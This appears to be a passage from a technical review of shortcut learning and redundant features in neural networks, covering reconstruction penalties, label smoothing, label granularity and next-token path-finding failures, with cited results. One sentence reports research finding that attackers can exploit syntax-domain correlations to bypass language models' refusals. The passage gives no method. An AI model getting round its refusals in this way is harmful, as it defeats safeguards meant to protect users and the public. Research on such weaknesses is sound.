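They designed this penalty to stop a network from relying mainly on whichever feature has the most copies among its units. In a network trained on coloured digits, they found that 26 of the 32 units in the last hidden layer followed the colour and only 4 followed the shape, even though shape predicted the label better. A max-margin readout gives equal weight to equally useful units, so a feature with many copies gets most of the total. In their theoretical example, a feature with five copies gets five sixths of the weight, and an equally useful feature with one copy gets one sixth. They prove that minimising the reconstruction error gives the two features equal total weight.

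They tested the penalty on images that pair each of the ten MNIST digits with a CIFAR-10 class, so that either half determines the label. A separate ResNet-18 processed each half. To measure reliance on the photograph, they replaced the digit's features with their average:

| Training | Accuracy from the photograph |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 51.9% |
| Readout retrained with cross-entropy | 52.7% |
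| Readout retrained with the reconstruction penalty | 59.1% |
| The same, then hidden layers retrained with cross-entropy | 63.7% |
| The same, then hidden layers retrained with the penalty | 68.1% |
| Network trained with uninformative digits | 88.5% |

The penalty made the network rely more on the photograph even though the photograph was redundant, but its accuracy was still 20 points below that of a network that had to learn from the photographs. The network trained with plain cross-entropy also used the photographs much more than Shah and colleagues' networks did on their two-part images, perhaps because each half had its own ResNet.

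The result depends on applying the penalty in stages. When Addepalli and colleagues started from a network trained with cross-entropy and retrained all the layers at once with the penalty, accuracy from the photograph reached only 54.1%. They warn that the hidden layers can make reconstruction easy by producing many copies of one simple feature, which would make narrow learning worse. The penalty also treats all features in the layer alike, whether or not they predict the class. They had not yet tested the penalty with features that are largely irrelevant to the task.

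They also report gains on DomainBed, a benchmark that tests classifiers on kinds of images missing from the training data. Average accuracy rose from 63.3% with ordinary training to 66.8% with the penalty. The gain was smaller, from 66.9% to 67.9%, when they combined the penalty with a method that averages a network's weights from different points in training.

### Rewards for diversity and other interventions

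Yunis first tried to broaden learning without changing the loss, using Shah and colleagues' images of a digit above a photograph of a car or truck. After training a small fully connected network, Yunis recorded the three input directions that each weight matrix amplified most. The next network started from new random weights and could not use those directions. Each later round ruled out more directions. In the first rounds, swapping a car photograph for a truck, or the reverse, had almost no effect on the networks' answers. In later rounds, the swap caused errors on more than 60% of images. Networks trained on cross-entropy can therefore learn to rely on the photograph if something prevents them from using the digit. The later networks also made more mistakes on ordinary test images, since the photographs are harder to classify.

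Ruling out directions did not work as well for larger networks. Yunis trained groups of ten ResNet-18s on small ImageNet photographs, combined their features and fitted a linear readout for CIFAR-100. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights reached 29.8% accuracy, and ruling out directions raised this only to 30.4%. A penalty on similarity between the networks raised it to 35.7%. This penalty compares which images each network represents as similar, so rearranging a network's units doesn't reduce it. A single network four times as wide reached only 25.1%. The penalty can therefore increase transferable information, but transfer to new classes doesn't directly test for redundant features.

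Yunis tried the same approach on small language models, using several versions of the similarity penalty, rewards for different predictions, and extra weight on text that earlier models had predicted poorly. None clearly improved on a group of models that differed only in their random starting weights. The similarity penalty made the internal representations look different, but the task's gradients remained similar, which suggests that the models satisfied the penalty without learning to do anything differently.

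Changing the architecture can also shift which features a network relies on, without any change to the loss. *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) trained networks on collages of MNIST and CIFAR images in which both parts predicted the label. Networks with the usual activation function, the rectified linear unit, relied mostly on the MNIST part. Replacing it with a function optimised for one of the parts shifted reliance towards that part, although with enough training the networks again came to rely mainly on the simple features. The search for these functions used validation images in which only one part was informative, so the method requires knowing in advance which feature to favour.

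### The case for dropping redundant features

Ignoring redundant features is an advantage under the information bottleneck, which penalises a representation for information about the input. Kudo (2025), in *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, defends this aim with the example of a network that distinguishes cows from camels by the colour of the background. People label the animals by their shape, so a representation that encodes shape can drop the background and reduce the penalty without losing any information about the label. Dropping the background also removes a feature that would mislead the network when a cow stands on sand.

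This reasoning has a limit that matters for shiftMNIST. If two features always occur together, a representation that holds both has no more information about the input than one that holds either alone. The bottleneck then does not favour dropping either feature and cannot identify the more reliable one. In Kudo's example, the bottleneck favours the shape only because the background sometimes doesn't match the animal.

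The mutual information in this objective is usually too hard to compute for a deep network, so the variational information bottleneck minimises a bound instead. It makes the representation $T$ random and adds a penalty for how far its distribution, given each input, departs from a fixed distribution $r(T)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(y|T)\right] + \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(T|x)\,\|\,r(T)\big).$$

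Kudo argues that label smoothing achieves a similar effect more simply. With $K$ classes, it replaces the one-hot label with a target that gives the correct class a probability of $1-\alpha+\alpha/K$ and each other class $\alpha/K$. For ten classes and $\alpha = 0.1$, these probabilities are 0.91 and 0.01.

Kudo treats the network's output as a class drawn at random from its predicted probabilities. If no input has two different labels and the network is flexible enough, the best network under cross-entropy always draws the correct class. With ten equally common classes, this output has 3.32 bits of information about the label and the same amount about the input. Label smoothing with $\alpha = 0.1$ lowers both amounts to 2.60 bits, which is also the best possible trade-off between keeping information about the label and discarding information about the input. Kudo proves that varying $\alpha$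 gives every such optimum. The theorem does not determine which features a network uses, because networks that rely on the pixel, the shape or both can all produce the same output. Kudo acknowledges that a network could compress its output and keep redundant information in its hidden layers.

Kudo trained networks on images that contained an intact MNIST digit and 12 cropped copies of it, which added no information beyond the intact digit, and then mapped the regions that most influenced each prediction. The network trained with cross-entropy responded to both the digit and the copies, while the one trained with label smoothing responded only to the digit. Their accuracies were almost the same, 97.99% and 98.05%. The paper's main comparison shows only three images, with more in an appendix, and a stronger test would alter the copies and measure how the scores change. Still, the maps suggest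 that a network trained with cross-entropy can learn redundant features, and that a different loss can lead it to learn fewer features.

Label smoothing and spectral decoupling are closely related, despite their different aims. For two classes, the smoothed loss equals

$$\log(1+e^{-m}) + \frac{\alpha}{2}m,$$

which is cross-entropy plus a penalty proportional to the margin instead of its square. With $\alpha = 0.1$, its minimum is at a margin of 2.9. The results need not conflict. In Kudo's images, as in the linear data used to test margin control, one feature predicts the label better than the others, and both penalties made networks depend more on that feature. A similar change to the loss can therefore count as a cure for narrow learning in one paper and as useful compression in another.

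### When using more features helps

Whether a broader network does better depends on what happens to each feature after training. Take the toy data in which pixel and shape both equal the label, and compare three networks that are equally good in training:

| Score | Pixel missing | Pixel points to the wrong class | Shape unreadable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × pixel | guesses | always wrong | always right |
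| 3 × pixel + 3 × shape | always right | guesses | always right |
| 6 × shape | always right | always right | guesses |

Using both the pixel and the shape protects the network when either one disappears. But if the pixel becomes misleading, the network that relies only on the shape does better. Using both features is therefore safer when nobody knows which one will fail, but if one is known to be unreliable, a network that ignores it is preferable.

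*Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (2026) analyses a similar case with one perfect signal and one shortcut. If the correlation between the shortcut and the label at test time is $\rho$, a network that gives the shortcut more weight than the signal has an error rate of $(1-\rho)/2$. This is 10% for a correlation of 0.8 and 90% for −0.8. A shortcut with less weight than the signal causes no errors in this model, but it can still increase the loss. With a weight of 3 on the signal and 2 on the shortcut, the margin falls from 5 to 1 when the shortcut is wrong, and the loss on that example rises from 0.007 to 0.31 nats.

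Learning more features can also reduce accuracy on data like the training set. In *Gradient Starvation*, spectral decoupling more than doubled worst-group accuracy on CelebA but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. The paper notes that learning only the dominant features can protect a network from overfitting if those features remain reliable. It compares the case where they become unreliable to a chess book that marks the best move in each position with a red arrow. A network that learns only to follow the arrows is useless on an unmarked board, while one that also learns chess can still play, although a misprinted arrow might mislead it.

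## Labels that carry more information, including next-token prediction

Independence cross-entropy, margin control and label smoothing all change the loss but keep the same set of classes. The argument from mutual information suggests another remedy, which is to keep cross-entropy and use a more informative label. A representation cannot hold more information about the label than the input does, and the input cannot hold more than the label's entropy:

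$$I(Y;Z) \le I(Y;X) \le H(Y).$$

Once a few features supply all of $I(Y;X)$, every other feature is redundant. A more detailed label can raise $I(Y;X)$ and leave fewer features redundant.

Suppose a collection of photographs is half animals, from 64 equally common breeds, and half vehicles, from 64 equally common models. The label "animal" or "vehicle" carries 1 bit of information. If every animal has visible fur, fur supplies that bit and ear shape adds nothing. A label that names the breed or model carries 7 bits. Fur still supplies only 1 of them, so a network can gain up to 6 more from ears, coat patterns and headlights. If the label is a caption such as "a wet spaniel asleep on a red sofa", even the colour of the sofa helps predict it.

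More detail never makes a feature cheaper to ignore. Let $Y'$ be a detailed label that determines the coarse label $Y$, as a breed determines "animal". The chain rule gives

$$I(Y';B|A) = I(Y;B|A) + I(Y';B|A,Y),$$

and the last term cannot be negative. It can be zero, though. If a planted pixel identified the exact breed, ear shape would still be redundant. Some detail also has nothing to do with the image, such as a caption writer's choice between "sofa" and "couch". It raises $H(Y)$ but not $I(Y;X)$.

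### The same images with coarser and finer labels

In *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity*, Hong, Cui and colleagues (2023) tested this on ImageNet-21k, which has about ten times as many images as the usual ImageNet and labels arranged in a hierarchy. They pretrained a vision transformer on the same images, each time with labels from a different level, then fine-tuned it on the usual 1,000 classes. The middle column gives the entropy the labels would have if all classes were equally common.

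| Classes in pretraining | Maximum label entropy (bits) | Accuracy after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 21,843 | 14.4 | 82.51% |
| 5,995 | 12.5 | 81.28% |
| 2,281 | 11.2 | 80.26% |
| 519 | 9.0 | 77.53% |
| 160 | 7.3 | 75.53% |
| 38 | 5.2 | 72.75% |

A network trained only on the usual ImageNet reached 77.91%, so pretraining on ten times as many images with 519 classes brought no benefit. Every row used the same images, so label detail probably caused the ten-point range. However, accuracy after fine-tuning doesn't show which features the coarse labels left out.

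Higher label entropy does not by itself improve pretraining. On iNaturalist 2021, a collection of nature photographs, Hong and colleagues pretrained networks with various labels and then fine-tuned them to recognise 11 broad groups. Finer biological labels lowered the error up to a point, after which it rose again. The error was very high when every image had its own label or when classes were assigned at random. A random label from a thousand equally common classes carries 9.97 bits, but nothing in a new image predicts it, so a network can only memorise the labels it was trained on.

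*Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (Hong, Cui and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the work, gives a proof for a convolutional network with one hidden layer trained on cross-entropy. Every training image contains a feature common to its class, such as a cat's ears, and a feature specific to its subclass, such as a breed's markings. When trained on class labels, the network reaches a very small training loss but still often misclassifies test images that lack the common feature, for any training time the theorem covers. When trained on subclass labels, it learns the specific features and classifies those images correctly.

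Under class labels, the specific features are redundant, as the information argument requires, but they are also rarer than the common feature because each appears in only one subclass. The theorem therefore combines the effects of missing information and rarity. Under subclass labels, the common feature becomes redundant because the subclass determines the class, but the network still learns both kinds of feature.

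Captions have shown a similar advantage over class labels. *Learning Visual Representations with Caption Annotations* (2020) trained ResNet-50s to predict either the annotated classes of images or frequent words in their captions, then froze the networks and fitted linear classifiers for other tasks. Every network trained on caption words did better than the one trained on classes. Comparisons between separately developed models are less reliable. *Is a Caption Worth a Thousand Images?* (2022) points out that in earlier comparisons of captions with image-only training, the models also differed in architecture, algorithm and data.

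### The next token as the label

Language models learn from the same loss. The input is the text so far, and the label is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows up to 15.6 bits per label, although real text is far more predictable than that. Every position in a text supplies another label, and the lowest achievable total loss is the entropy of the whole text:

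$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(X_t\,|\,X_1,\dots,X_{t-1}) = H(X_1,\dots,X_T).$$

A feature that doesn't help predict the next token may help predict a later one. In a detective story, knowing who had the key in the first chapter rarely helps predict the next word, but it may help predict the culprit's name in the last chapter. The incentive to represent the feature is therefore the total reduction in loss over all the tokens it helps predict. In a transformer, computations at later positions use the activations at earlier positions, so training on the loss for a late token also changes how the network processes earlier ones.

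Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, studied this with sequences from known random processes. Each process moves between hidden states and emits a token at every step. A belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. If $\eta$ is the current belief state, written as a row of probabilities, and $T^{(x)}_{ij}$ is the probability that state $i$ emits token $x$ and moves to state $j$, then seeing $x$ changes the belief state to

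$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\,T^{(x)}}{\eta\,T^{(x)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where $\mathbf 1$ is a column of ones, so the division makes the probabilities sum to 1.

One of their examples is a process that repeats 0, 1 and a random bit. Suppose an observer starts at an unknown point in the cycle. After seeing 01, the observer knows that a random bit comes next. After seeing 10, the observer knows that the next token is the fixed 0 or the fixed 1, with equal probability. In both cases, each digit has a 50% chance of coming next, so telling the cases apart does not lower the loss on the next token.

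Distinguishing 01 from 10 does lower the loss one step later. If the next token is 0, the sequences become 010 and 100. The first must continue with 0 and the second with 1. A model that had merged the two cases could do no better than assign each token probability 1/2, which gives a loss of 1 bit.

Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on a process that emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 when exactly one of them is 1. The process has 36 belief states, many with the same next-token prediction. They fitted a linear map from the network's activations to the belief states and compared the distances between states. Distances in the network's representation closely matched distances between the true belief states ($R^2 = 0.95$), but poorly matched distances between next-token predictions ($R^2 = 0.31$).

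The network therefore distinguished states that required the same immediate output. These distinctions were recoverable only from all layers together and had mostly disappeared by the final layer, which only has to predict the next token. Image classifiers showed the same difference between hidden layers and logits.

A recurrent network carries a single state forward, so to predict the next token as well as possible, it provably must keep everything in the past that helps predict the whole future. A transformer can reread earlier tokens, so it is less clear that this requirement applies, and the experiments support it only for processes with three to five hidden states. They also test only whether the belief states can be decoded from the network, so they don't show whether the network uses them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025)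 found that for another of these processes, the geometry of activations partway through the network differed from that of the belief states, and only the final output matched it.

### When earlier answers reveal later ones

Summing the loss over a text does not guarantee that a model learns every useful feature. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, designed a path-finding task to show this. Several paths of equal length lead away from a start node, and the goal lies at the end of one of them. The prompt lists the connections in random order and names the start and the goal, and the model must write out the path from start to goal. Only the first step involves a choice, and the simplest way to make it is to trace the path back from the goal.

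During training, the model receives the correct earlier nodes when it predicts each later one, a practice known as teacher forcing. Every node after the first is then easy to predict, because the model can look up the single connection leading onward from the previous node. The goal therefore adds information only about the first node, where it provides $\log_2 d$ bits for $d$ paths, or 2.32 bits for five.

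They trained models on 200,000 graphs until the models made no mistakes on the training set. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-2 Large, a pretrained language model, on new graphs of the same shape. In the third column, dummy tokens replaced the correct earlier nodes. In the last column, the model wrote the path backwards from the goal.

| Graph | Standard training | Earlier nodes hidden | Path reversed |
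|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 49.2% | 0% | 99.9% |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |

Models trained the standard way did no better than choosing a path at random. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. Hiding the earlier nodes let GPT-2 Large solve the task on the shorter paths, but small models trained from scratch succeeded only on the simplest graph.

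Learning to trace a whole path would lower the loss on new graphs, unlike learning the digit's shape in shiftMNIST, so a missing incentive doesn't explain the failure. The models lowered the training loss by memorising the first nodes. Once a model learns the shortcut of looking up the later nodes, those labels no longer help it learn to trace a path. Only the first node's label still can, and it gives no credit for getting some of the steps right. For example, with ten candidate operations for each of five steps, a search without partial credit has 100,000 combinations to consider. In line with this account, GPT-2 Large also failed when the first node was its only label.

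### Later work on the path-finding task

Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, reproduced the failure on graphs of only nine nodes, with new graphs throughout training. He then made the task learnable while keeping teacher forcing. Some of his changes blocked the shortcut by hiding or replacing part of the earlier answer. He also used changes that left the shortcut available, such as sometimes naming a node partway along the path instead of the final goal, or mixing graphs of different sizes.

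He attributes this to each change adding easier versions of the same problem, from which the model can build up the full method. If he is right, the shortcut is not the only cause of the failure, and blocking it is not always necessary. All his methods worked less well as the graphs grew. He argues that the task is too fragile to support broad conclusions about next-token prediction.

Training models to predict more than one token at a time also helps. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, used graphs with two paths of five nodes. Models trained to predict only the next token stayed at 50% accuracy, while those trained to predict the next two reached 100% with 500,000 examples. On a set of logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 10.4% with next-token training to 87.5% with training to predict seven tokens.

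The extra target adds no information to the label, because the first node on the path determines the second. But the model has to predict the second node before it has seen the first, so it cannot look up the answer. The improvement therefore comes from how training proceeds, not from a higher entropy ceiling. Training a model to predict several tokens can also make next-token prediction worse, as several such objectives did in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025).

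Models can also learn more than the loss requires. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, had models memorise one fixed graph instead of reading a new one in each prompt. The models then found paths they had never seen in full, even on very large graphs. They had arranged the nodes internally so that distances reflected the number of steps between them. This arrangement appeared even without any path-finding examples. A plain table of neighbouring nodes would have fitted the memorised connections equally well, so cross-entropy gave no incentive to prefer the arrangement.

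Extra labels can even lower accuracy. In *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, Zhang and Chen (2026) trained small transformers on single facts and on sentences that combined two facts, such as "the birthplace of the mother of a". They tested the models on combinations whose intermediate person had appeared only in single facts. Standard models failed almost completely. A model that ran its layers twice and passed the intermediate person along as a token reached 0.99 accuracy when the loss was only on the answer. With a loss on every token, the same model peaked at 0.78 and ended at 0.49.

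Chance patterns in the training text explain only part of this decline. When Zhang and Chen replaced the unpredictable labels with idealised probabilities, accuracy still ended at 0.58. When they then removed every label in the two-fact sentences except the answer, accuracy stayed at 0.99 or above. The results come from one artificial language, and the cause of the decline is still unknown.

### Shortcuts in current language models

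Language models trained on broad data still use shortcuts. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) reports that they rely on correlations between sentence structure and subject area, and that an attacker can exploit this to bypass refusals. The paper describes its results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 as tentative, because the presence of the correlation in those models' training data was not confirmed. The experiments did not include reasoning models.

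Fine-tuning a language model as a classifier returns to labels that carry very little information. *Do Latent Tokens Think?* (2025) examined Coconut, a method that trains models to reason in hidden activations instead of words. The researchers altered multiple-choice questions so that C was correct 75% of the time. After fine-tuning, about 70% of the model's wrong answers were C, compared with roughly 30% for the original model. If the other three answers are equally common, the label's entropy before the model reads the question is 1.21 bits instead of 2. An optimal classifier for that training set would also choose C when it had no other evidence, so only part of the shift is excessive.

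In *Shortcuts in the Tail*, Sun and Troitskii (2026) fine-tuned three instruction-following models on four classification tasks, then removed the weaker components of the resulting weight changes. On CivilComments, this reduced the accuracy gap associated with the shortcut by up to a factor of five, while accuracy fell by less than 2 percentage points. Fine-tuning apparently added much of the shortcut, though they describe their evidence as preliminary.

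Fine-tuning does not always have this effect. *Belief-Sim* (2026) fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and Mistral models to predict how susceptible different groups of people are to misinformation. When only the output heads had been trained, removing or altering the shortcut features changed almost none of the answers. With full fine-tuning, the most notable case was a Qwen model that changed 11% of its answers. Leaving the pretrained features unchanged during fine-tuning may therefore protect a model from relying on shortcuts, much as retraining only the readout did for image classifiers.

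There is little direct evidence on whether scale reduces reliance on shortcuts. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, neither more data nor larger models helped next-token training on the original path-finding task. On graphs that branched at every node, where looking up the next connection no longer gave the answer, accuracy improved with both. This pattern is consistent with what the two-part code predicts about more data.

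*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) tested much larger models on a version of the task that asks only for the first node, so there are no earlier answers to copy. A small transformer learned to look ahead three steps, and fine-tuned GPT-4o managed five. GPT-5.4, with examples in the prompt and its written reasoning turned off, reached seven. These figures measure planning depth, not reliance on shortcuts, but they suggest that increasing scale only slowly makes up for a label that doesn't reward partial progress. When the models learned to write out each step back from the goal, each step became its own label, and after only 20 training updates they solved graphs that required twenty steps.
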